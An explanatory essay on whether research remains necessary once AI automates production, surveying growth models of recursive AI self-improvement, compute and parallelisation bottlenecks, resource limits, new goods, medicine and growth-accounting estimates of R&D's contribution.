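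The difference is large because each improvement in technology supports so much extra machinery. At α = 0.95, doubling the level of technology eventually supports about a million times as many machines (2 to the power 20). With λ = 1 and β = 3, the same doubling makes ideas only eight times harder to find. In the last row, machines multiply at a constant rate even if technology doesn't change, so research effort grows exponentially whatever the two exponents are. Improvements in technology then make the machines multiply faster.

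In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh reach a similar result by counting tasks. Once machines can do enough of the tasks in both production and research, output in their model becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. This happens because each doubling of output takes less time than the last. If the first takes four years, the next two, the next one, and so on, an unlimited number of doublings fits into eight years.

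An economy can't produce infinite output, so something the model leaves out has to stop the process. Land and minerals are the obvious candidates, if they turn out to be hard to replace. Trammell and Korinek show that in that case growth eventually slows even with everything automated, as long as β is larger than λ. If λ/β is one third, though, the slowdown wouldn't begin until natural resources earned a third of all income, and they earn less than 5% now. The number of useful technologies may also be finite, in which case β eventually has to rise without limit and progress stops.

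Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets a much calmer result from similar ingredients. While science still needs human brains, technology in his model depends on the number of scientists, and therefore on population. Once AI can do all scientific work, it depends on computing power instead, and growth can continue even if the population shrinks. With AI in both production and science,

growth rate of output = growth rate of computing power × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

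In Restrepo's model, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where the 1 comes from AI in production and the 1/β from AI in science. He doesn't include crowding among researchers, so λ is 1 and Bloom's ratio corresponds to β = 3. If computing power grows 20% a year, output grows 20% a year with AI only in production, 6.7% with AI only in science, and 26.7% with both. He also calculates that if people discount the future by 1% a year and value each 1% rise in consumption equally, about 24% of computing power should go to science in the long run, and more at the start. American companies now spend roughly 3% of GDP on R&D.

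Restrepo's model has no singularity because he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. In Trammell and Korinek's models, a richer economy builds more machines, so output feeds back into research. Restrepo justifies the fixed rate by pointing to Moore's law, the doubling of chip efficiency roughly every 18 months, but that doubling required an ever larger workforce of chip researchers. The 20% growth in his production-only case may therefore depend on people or AI continuing to do research.

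### Loops between industries

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine whether computing power grows at a fixed rate or its growth feeds back into further growth. Their model has several research sectors, such as AI software and computing hardware, and progress in each makes research in the others more productive.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that doubling research effort eventually makes both AI software and chips 1.5 times as efficient. Either gain alone would less than double the number of virtual researchers that a given budget can run, so a loop within one industry would fade. But virtual researchers need both software and chips, so the gains multiply, and the same budget can run 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as many. That is more than the original doubling, so the loop linking the two industries strengthens each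 time round.

Higher output creates a second loop by paying for more chips and more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Checking this condition requires knowing labour's share of income today, how hard ideas are to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in computing hardware than in other sectors, so automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods. In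 a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

These thresholds look surprisingly low because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one. A huge supply of AI labour in 13% of tasks can then keep raising output indefinitely, even if people do the other 87% no faster than before. With an elasticity below one, the human tasks become weak links that limit output, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important, but show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. The speed required is harder to determine than whether AI has reached 13%.

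The six-year simulation leaves out these bottlenecks, so it shows how strong the loops could be without them but is a poor guide to timing. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to approach a singularity. The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, a much more demanding condition than the 5% elsewhere.

### Software that improves itself

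Software gets special attention because it can improve without more hardware. If a lab finds an algorithm that runs the same AI on half the chips, it can immediately run twice as many virtual researchers on its existing chips, and they can look for the next improvement. With a fixed stock of chips, this loop speeds up if λ ÷ β for software is above 1, and the historical record suggests that it is slightly above.

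In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure directly whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of staff and chips stopped growing. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the feedback loop can sustain its own acceleration.

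Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. On past evidence, each tripling of efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For the next tripling to come as quickly, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. At that rate, research effort rises only about 1.9-fold, so the next tripling takes longer and the feedback loop fades.

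Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its weakest number is the 9%, which relies on people judging their own speed and also seems to be rising. The threshold may also be higher than 15%. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and algorithms aren't improving faster to match, each unit of research is achieving less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

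The estimate also counts only the extra research that a better AI does per unit of computing spent on AI workers. *TasteVal* (2026) adds research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. It tests AI systems against human experts and finds that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, this result raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better taste alone sets off a singularity. Taste would add enough to Cunningham and colleagues' 9% to pass their threshold only if AI directed experiments that account for roughly two fifths of research spending. But the test covers only part of research taste, and the 88% depends on an assumption about the rest.

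### Why experiments need chips

Taste matters so much because, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object in writing for Epoch AI, researchers find better algorithms mostly by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Among software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each growing three- to fourfold a year. It would be odd for the two to track each other so closely if clever ideas could replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing for experiments and other work that never went directly into a released model.

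How much a fixed supply of chips limits a software explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Erdil and Barnett say they have no good estimate of this for AI research, so they use 0.7, a figure from manufacturing. At that value, unlimited researchers with a fixed number of chips would get only about five times as much research done. A software-only explosion would then stop before efficiency had improved tenfold, and the next step would be to build more chips, which takes factories.

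*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other (the elasticity of substitution), using data on research computing and wages at AI companies. Its two models give opposite answers. In the basic model, the two replace each other easily, so chips wouldn't hold back a software explosion. In the second model, useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the most advanced training runs, so each one needs more computing power every year. The elasticity is then close to zero, and extra researchers without extra chips add almost nothing. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments teach enough about large models. The data can't settle that yet, so the paper proposes randomised trials.

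Better taste in choosing experiments only partly answers the objection. A lab that picks better experiments needs fewer of them, so it gets more out of the same chips. But if useful experiments have to be very large, even a lab with perfect taste can run only a few at a time and has to wait for each one to finish.

The quality of the researchers may be a separate limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently AI does them. Making AI more efficient is like adding more students. If some tasks need someone of Radford's ability and AI can't do them yet, those tasks can limit the pace of research overall.

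*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that once research is very fast, the time needed to develop the next model limits how quickly the self-improvement loop can strengthen. The paper also extends the logic of linked industries to companies. If labs share their improvements, the field can accelerate even when no single lab could alone.

Even a successful software explosion might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. AI could get extremely good at that, and perhaps at mathematics and other work that is easy to check, without getting much better at everything else people pay for. It might also improve only one part of its own training. If a model's training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half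 and can't fall much further until the other step improves.

### A million researchers at once

All these models allow extra researchers to be less useful than the first ones, but they assume that enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this assumption can't be right. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before working on the next one.

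He therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, which is anything that lets people or AIs divide up research, work at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator of the factory, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment this technology limits how many researchers can be useful, and raising the limit also takes research.

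The result depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the earlier conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth explodes later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep increasing.

AI research, like the factory, has steps that must happen in order. Some of the calculations in training need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more training runs at once but don't make a single run finish sooner. A lab can't avoid this sequence by testing every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 10 trillion possible models.

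AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies start out knowing the same things and can read each other's work immediately. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ from each other more than people do.

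Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start duplicating each other's work. Until somebody does this, forecasts that multiply the number of researchers by millions rely on a λ measured on much smaller increases. This uncertainty matters most for the software-only loop and the size of the initial burst, and less for an economy whose machines already do all the production, which grows quickly even if research never speeds up.

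Automated research may also weaken companies' incentive to pay for research. In many growth models, companies do research to earn profits from being ahead, and those profits last only until a competitor does better. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a faster yeast, and the licence brings in $400,000 a year. The company recovers its costs only if nobody finds a better yeast for two and a half years. If every competitor has automated researchers, a better one may turn up in three months, in which case nobody has a reason to start the search. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research lowers growth. Inventions in that model take two stages, and speeding up one stage shortens the period of profits that would have paid for the other.

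This is a weaker barrier than the need for chips or the limits on working in parallel, because people can change incentives. Governments already pay for research that companies won't fund. Automation also makes research cheaper, and if finding the yeast costs $50,000 instead of $1 million, three months of licence fees would cover it. A company that expects to make the next discovery itself loses less when its current one becomes obsolete, and Trammell notes that AI researchers, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

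## What more machines cannot supply

Self-copying machines could make today's goods very plentiful without any research. But they wouldn't create more land or copper, or produce goods that nobody has invented. These gaps give several reasons to want research even after production is automated, though not all of them make it "needed" in the same sense.

### Land, energy and copper

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources are hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Once machines do all the work and keep multiplying, they become so plentiful that only resources hold output back, and output approaches

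output = Z × W

In this model, the quantity of natural resources is fixed, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises from under 5% now towards 100%. Growth stops, however much people save, unless the economy can make more from each unit of resources. Only better technology makes that possible, so by this argument lasting growth needs research.

Research would slow down too, because machines that do research also use resources. If λ, the effect of extra researchers, is 1 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 3, each doubling of Z takes four times as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the second takes 40 and the third 160. Output keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

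Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, so energy use could double about 12 times before reaching that rate. This would take a long time at today's growth rates, but only 12 to 25 years if energy use grew as fast as the robot economy in Binder's calculations, which doubles every year or two.

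Fusion power wouldn't add much room for energy use to grow on Earth, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by around 25 degrees Celsius. Solar farms in space that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output could increase energy use more than a billion-fold, but nobody knows how to build them on that scale.

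MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that increasing energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known deposits, plus those geologists expect to find, hold about 6.6 billion. The Earth's crust contains some 130 trillion tonnes, but nearly all of it is too thinly spread to mine at a profit. More mining machines of the present kind wouldn't solve this, but raising Z would, for example with a better way of refining poor rock or a solar plant that needs less copper.

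Resources also seem to have stayed cheap partly because of past research. Trammell and Korinek note that, in most estimates, energy is hard to replace over a few years but easier to replace over longer periods. They take this as a sign that resources' share of income has stayed low only because people kept finding better ways to use them. If so, the share might not stay at 5% if research stopped. The earlier calculation, in which growth with fixed technology continued until there were 95 trillion times as many machines, assumed a constant 5% share.

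None of this requires machines to do the research. But if human researchers keep raising productivity by 1.25% a year, it will be about 20% higher after 15 years, while the economy might double ten times in that time. The faster production grows, the sooner it reaches limits that human researchers can't raise quickly enough.

Research might find a substitute for copper, but it can't remove some other limits, such as the number of original Rembrandts. Trammell estimates a roughly one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and the human touch.

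### Whether ideas run out

Research can sustain growth only while there is something left to find. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that current growth rates can't physically last another ten thousand years. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes the arithmetic. If the world economy kept doubling roughly every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹³⁰ economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in under 700 years.

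Hanson expects that people will eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms. After that, growth could come only from reaching more atoms. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. The growth rate could therefore be at most about 0.3% a year a thousand years after expansion into space begins, and 0.03% after ten thousand years.

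The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. He argued that once virtual reality works well, everyone could rule a simulated utopia, where growth of 1% or even 10% a year could continue forever. Hanson thinks simulated lives could be enjoyable but are unlikely to be good enough to provide such enormous gains. Caplan's argument also requires the value people get from each atom of computer to rise without limit. A finite number of atoms doesn't rule that out, since nobody knows how good the best arrangement would be, but this uncertainty isn't a reason to expect it.

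If the pool of useful technologies is finite, technical progress must eventually stop. The growth record doesn't show how close that point is, though Trammell says in an interview with Epoch AI that he used to think it did. By Michael Kremer's estimates, over roughly a million years before modern growth, doubling the population doubled the rate of progress, so ideas weren't getting harder to find. Over the last century, research effort has had to grow three times as fast as productivity. Extending this trend of ideas becoming harder to find leads to a ceiling.

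Trammell now thinks the comparison is probably misleading. The ancient record measures how quickly people produced more people, whereas modern growth consists mostly of new and better goods. Modern companies also spend some of their research money on taking customers from each other. If an online shop spends billions on logistics but its customers would have been almost as happy shopping at Walmart, research spending rises a lot while output barely rises, even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. A finite pool of ideas is therefore a reason to doubt that research can sustain growth for ever, but not to think that growth is about to stop.

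### A society with nothing but horses

Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* describes a society, loosely based on the Mongol Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is the horse. People there can ride horses, drink their milk and use their skins. Going from one horse to five makes a big difference, but going from 500 to 505 makes almost none. As people get more horses, their welfare rises towards a ceiling, which Trammell thinks is lower than the welfare of a middle-class American today. If so, a Mongol economy with automated horse breeding and no research would never catch up with ours, even with an unlimited number of horses.

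Trammell turns this into a model in which welfare depends on both how many kinds of goods exist and how much people consume. In one simple version, a person who consumes c units of a good, where c is at least 1, gets welfare of 1 − 1/c from it. All goods cost the same, so people divide their spending equally among them.

| Kinds of goods | Welfare with 10 units in all | With 100 | With 1,000 | With no limit |
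| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 1.996 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 4.975 | 5 |

In this version, someone with ten units spread over two goods is better off than someone with unlimited amounts of one. Automated production moves people to the right in the table, and research moves them down. The two also complement each other, because people gain more from a wider range of goods when they can afford plenty of each.

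To raise the ceiling, a new good has to do something that no quantity of the old ones could. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't, since anyone could already buy two loaves. Most growth models that include new products, going back to Paul Romer's in 1990, assume that old goods can always make up for missing ones. These models therefore understate how much people gain from growth, according to the abstract of Trammell's 2023 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*.

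Trammell argues that a million horses would make a man feel like Genghis Khan only if other people had fewer. If every household had a million, that feeling could not make up for having no antibiotics. The problem may also remain after statisticians correct their measure of inflation. The usual correction is to estimate how much extra income people would need to be as well off without the new good as with it. For the horse society there may be no such income, because no amount of money spent on horses would be enough.

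The argument depends on how quickly people tire of having more of the same goods, and the evidence on that is indirect. Investors accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares, which suggests that extra money soon loses its value to them. Yet they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests that its value falls slowly. New goods would explain both behaviours, since money will buy more kinds of things in 30 years. But Trammell points out that acquired habits, or a wish to keep up with the neighbours, would also explain them.

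Robin Hanson doubts that variety is worth much. His Overcoming Bias post *Variety Is Shallow* draws on shopping data from Byron Sharp's book *How Brands Grow*. Most people are slightly more likely to buy the brand they bought last time, and otherwise choose almost at random, in proportion to each brand's popularity. Pizza restaurants compete with burger restaurants nearly as much as with each other. Hanson concludes that people mostly want to look as if they have particular tastes, and that fewer products, made more cheaply, might leave everyone better off.

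That is a good argument against a fortieth breakfast cereal but a much weaker one against new kinds of goods, because Sharp's data cover choices between brands of existing products, and Trammell's model leaves out products that are easy to swap for old ones. *New Products*, by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, estimates the gains from products launched between 2002 and 2021 using stock market reactions to their announcements. It puts the gains at around 0.2% to 0.4% of American GDP a year, with a small minority of products accounting for most of them. So Hanson may well be right about most new products, while the few that matter still raise the ceiling. The estimate can't test the ceiling itself, because it converts every gain into money.

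A more serious doubt is whether everyone's wants are limited. In a comment on Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Jess Riedel points out that some people want to explore the Andromeda galaxy or build computers the size of Jupiter. Such people could keep using more machines almost indefinitely.

Others who have all the machine-made goods they want might prefer more human work to new products from laboratories. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more when a person had made it than when AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply and the price of the AI print didn't change. Trammell replies that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people with plenty of yurts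 and yogurt would spend everything else on singers. That didn't happen, because people invented other things to buy. He expects the same to happen again but says it could go either way, and Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle it.

If Trammell is right, research is needed to make lives better, even in an economy that is already growing fast, but it might not speed up measured growth. With more kinds of goods to improve, each gets a smaller share of the researchers, so a society that invents more kinds of goods can have slower measured GDP growth than one that keeps improving a few old products.

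### Diseases without cures

Automated production could greatly improve health without any new medicine. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades and still kills people in places where clinics and drugs are scarce. Machines that build clinics, make the drugs and deliver them would save many of these people. They could not do the same for people with Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure.

Money can't buy a treatment that doesn't exist. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that death rates were high even among the wealthy at the start of the nineteenth century because there was almost no effective medicine. He asks whether a reader would choose to live 200 years ago with an arbitrarily large budget. For anyone who says no, the gain since then is infinite when measured in money. Horii also shows that if the benefit from existing goods has an upper limit, being able to buy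 new ones can be worth more than a budget that grows exponentially.

Automated production would probably also make cures more valuable. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. Trammell points out in the Epoch AI interview that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine, although the share has fallen slightly in the United States and some other rich countries in recent years. If everyone owned as many goods as they could use, people would have good reason to put much of their remaining effort into medical research.

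This is the clearest case of research being needed for better lives, and it applies from the first day of a post-AGI economy, not only once growth slows. It is less clear whether automating the research would help quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. If doctors have to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug works, a million AI researchers could design a better trial but would still have to wait the five years. Institutions add further delays. Even in the pandemic, the American drug regulator did not meet on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the companies announced the results of their final trial.

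### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They assume that productivity normally grows 1.25% a year while the number of researchers grows 4%. With λ at 0.75, making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as many researchers immediately. The difficulty of finding new ideas then also rises ten times as fast, so the number of researchers has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Altogether, research effort has to rise roughly 620-fold.

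They think AI would supply far more than that. The earlier projection of about 280 years of progress in a decade uses their conservative case, in which AI companies can't make training runs larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Even then, better algorithms multiply research effort by 2.5 each year and additional chips double it, so it grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold in a decade.

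The result then depends on how well so much thinking turns into progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two complications. Research also needs laboratories and physical work, which account for about 30% of its cost. And some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so they try a formula, suggested by Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. Solving the different versions for a ten-million-fold increase gives these results:

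| How research effort turns into progress | Years of normal progress in ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Their main formula | about 280 |
| The same, with laboratories and physical work fixed at today's level | about 170 |
| Each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount | about 70 |
| The same, with ideas also getting harder to find | about 35 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear under the fixed-amount formula. They calculate that progress would reach 19.6% a year by the end of the decade, but the average over the decade is only a little over half that. About three or four times the normal pace looks like a much safer conclusion than a century in a decade, unless laboratories turn out to be harder to replace with thinking than the second row assumes.

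At 1.25% a year, a century of technological progress makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive, which is less than two doublings. An automated economy could get the same increase in output in two to four years by copying machines, so progress matters less for fast growth alone than one might expect. Better technology would speed up the copying, but its larger effect would be on what people have. The last century's progress included penicillin, oral contraceptives and the internet, and copying the machines of 1925 would have produced none of them. This supports the claim that research is needed for better lives, and that automating it would bring the improvements much sooner.

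Progress wouldn't speed up equally in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend on reasoning or simulation. They argue that average progress across fields could still reach a century's worth even if medicine made none. That may be true, but people waiting for a cure would gain little from faster progress in mathematics.

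### Weapons and defences

Dangerous technologies would arrive faster too. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens that spread faster and kill more reliably than natural ones, and armed drones the size of a beetle. They estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one of these drones for every person on Earth. Research would also produce defences, such as lighting that kills germs in indoor air and better systems for spotting new diseases, but it matters whether these arrive before the weapons do.

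People's ability to make decisions wouldn't speed up as much. If history from 1925 had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

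Trammell also gives a reason for caution about new products. People who already have as much as they want of everything on sale have little to spend money on except staying alive, so they should be willing to pay a lot for safety. Exciting new products give them a reason to take more risks. People who care mainly about the distant future might therefore want to slow the invention of new products for a while, even though new products are a main source of long-run welfare gains in his model.

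But stopping research wouldn't make an automated economy safe. Nuclear weapons already exist, so building more of them takes only production. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange of today's arsenals, but much more likely if automated industry made those arsenals many times larger. A country that automated its factories and gave up research could still build these larger arsenals, but would have no new defences against them.

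## What past growth says about the value of research

Companies and governments have paid for organised research for generations, so we can check the growth models' assumptions about research against historical statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses growth accounting, the method from the opening section, and also estimates how much R&D contributes to capital deepening and to total factor productivity (TFP). These are its figures for American private business outside farming from 1987 to 2023. They don't add up exactly because of rounding.

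| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| Capital deepening | 0.9 |
| – computers and other information equipment | 0.3 |
| – R&D, as an asset of the company that paid for it | 0.1 |
| – software and other intellectual property | 0.2 |
| – buildings and all other equipment | 0.2 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.3 |
| TFP | 0.8 |
| – benefits of private R&D that spread to other companies | 0.2 |
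| – everything else | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 |

### A fifth of productivity growth

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, used an earlier edition of these figures to estimate that R&D has produced only about 20% of American productivity growth since 1988. They start with the 0.2 points a year that the Bureau attributes to private R&D, then add another 0.2 points for public R&D. Public R&D is only about a quarter of all R&D spending, but the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens found that it accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth. The total of 0.4 points is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the 1.9 points of annual growth in output per hour.

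Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of productivity growth to capital deepening. Much of the rest comes from better management, the spread of known methods between companies, and learning by doing. As a check, they compare contributions to growth with spending. Capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as private R&D, and Americans also invest about five times as much in capital ($5 trillion a year) as in private R&D ($1 trillion).

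Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, for two reasons. In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI that did only research would still add at least a few percentage points a year to growth.

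The same numbers imply that an automated economy should do more research than today's. If R&D has a fifth of the effect of labour but uses a twentieth of the workers, an extra worker can add as much as four times more output in research than elsewhere. To maximise output, the owner of a very large AI workforce would put about one in six AI workers into research, more than three times the current proportion. Companies have little reason to go that far, because most of the benefit of their research goes to others.

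### Learning by doing

Erdil and Barnett expect an automated economy to improve its technology largely outside laboratories. Suppose an oven factory finds ways to cut the cost of an oven by 10% each time the total number it has ever built doubles. If production grows 2% a year, the total takes about 35 years to double. If robots double production every year, the cost falls by about 10% every year. The larger economy also has more to reinvest, and together these effects could accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

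Growth accounting can't separate the effect of learning by doing from that of management and other unmeasured factors, but it does allow a rough ceiling. Suppose learning by doing produced all of the 0.4 percentage points of TFP growth that Erdil and Barnett don't attribute to R&D. Business output grew 2.9% a year over roughly the same period, so each 1% of output growth would have raised productivity by about 0.14%. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.5 a year, which is within the range of Binder's calculations, learning alone would then raise productivity by about 7% a year.

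That would be several times today's TFP growth from all sources. The real figure is probably much lower, since management and the spread of known methods must explain some of the 0.4 points. But a robot baker that notices a hot spot in the oven could tell every other robot baker the same day, whereas people often have to learn such things separately.

Learning by doing could therefore replace some of what research contributes to fast growth. It does less to improve lives, because practice at making aspirin makes aspirin cheaper but doesn't lead to a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

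### What the 20% leaves out

The Bureau's 0.2 points cover only spillovers, meaning the benefits of private R&D to companies other than the one that paid for it. BLS's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the total effect also includes the direct benefit to the company that paid. Adding the table's 0.1 points for that benefit raises R&D's share of productivity growth from 20% to about 25%.

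The direct benefit may have grown recently. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, puts it at 0.3 points in both 2023 and 2024. But single-year figures are unreliable. The benefit was 0.6 points in 2020, when working hours fell sharply and R&D per hour therefore jumped, and zero in 2021.

Spillovers are also hard to observe. The Bureau adds up past R&D spending, allows for knowledge going out of date, and applies an assumed rate of return. In earlier editions, that rate was 30% a year for private R&D. If the true return were twice as high, the 0.2 points would become 0.4.

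A larger problem is that growth accounting measures what each input added directly, not what would have happened without it. In the bakery from the opening section, a better yeast makes each oven more profitable, so the owner buys more ovens. Growth accounting counts the extra ovens as capital deepening, although the owner wouldn't have bought them without the yeast. With the bakery's cube-root rule, each 1% of TFP growth eventually leads to about 1.5% more output once the extra ovens are in place. The 0.5 points a year from R&D therefore become roughly 0.7 points, or 35% of productivity growth.

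Counting computers raises research's share of productivity growth further. The Bureau's measure of the capital in computers grew 14.6% a year from 1987 to 2023, compared with 1.5% for buildings. Much of the growth in computer capital came from faster computers, because statisticians treat a better computer as more capital. If we credit research with all 0.3 points from information equipment, its share rises to around half.

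So 20% is a reasonable estimate of how much growth R&D added directly, but it is too low as an estimate of how much growth depended on R&D. Erdil and Barnett reply that too many other factors affect TFP for R&D to explain most of the differences between countries and periods. Even if R&D explained all of them, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assume, 1% more R&D would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. Erdil and Barnett agree that long-run growth requires new technology, so their argument is strongest for the first decades of an automated economy, when machines can still multiply quickly without it.

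### A record made by human researchers

All these figures describe research by people, whose numbers grew by a few per cent a year. They give a fair idea of the effect of having 10% more researchers, but not of having a thousand times as many, or of having researchers who can read every paper in their field.

Erdil and Barnett argue that scientists have already automated much of their work, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, without any dramatic acceleration. The economist Charles Jones makes a similar point about the whole economy. In Conversable Economist's summary, many of the great inventions since 1870 automated some of the work of finding new ideas, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may only do the same for a while longer.

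However, people using these tools still decided what to try next. A scientist takes decades to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and faster instruments don't change that. The historical record is therefore good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about full automation. Epoch AI separately objects that AI research needs computing power for experiments. This objection doesn't depend on the historical record.

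### Which jobs go first

Erdil and Barnett also expect research to be late to automate, because most of it isn't abstract reasoning. For example, they judge that only six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, an American survey of occupations, need abstract reasoning alone. These include writing articles, applying for grants and setting standard drug dosages, but only one of the six is among the five most important tasks on the list. They also used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work needs physical presence or complex use of computers.

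They therefore predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research. Workers and voters would see several waves of disruption before science sped up much.

In 2026 events took a different order, at least in mathematics. AI systems proved famous theorems, while American unemployment was 4.0% in November (HRD America, "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs," December 2026). Some companies have cut staff. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), by the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones above), describes how the payments company Block went from 10,000 employees to under 6,000 and said AI tools meant it needed fewer. But an unemployment rate of 4.0% doesn't show a general wave of job losses. Unemployment is an imperfect measure of how much work AI has taken over, since people whose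 tasks it takes over may find other work or keep the same job with different tasks.

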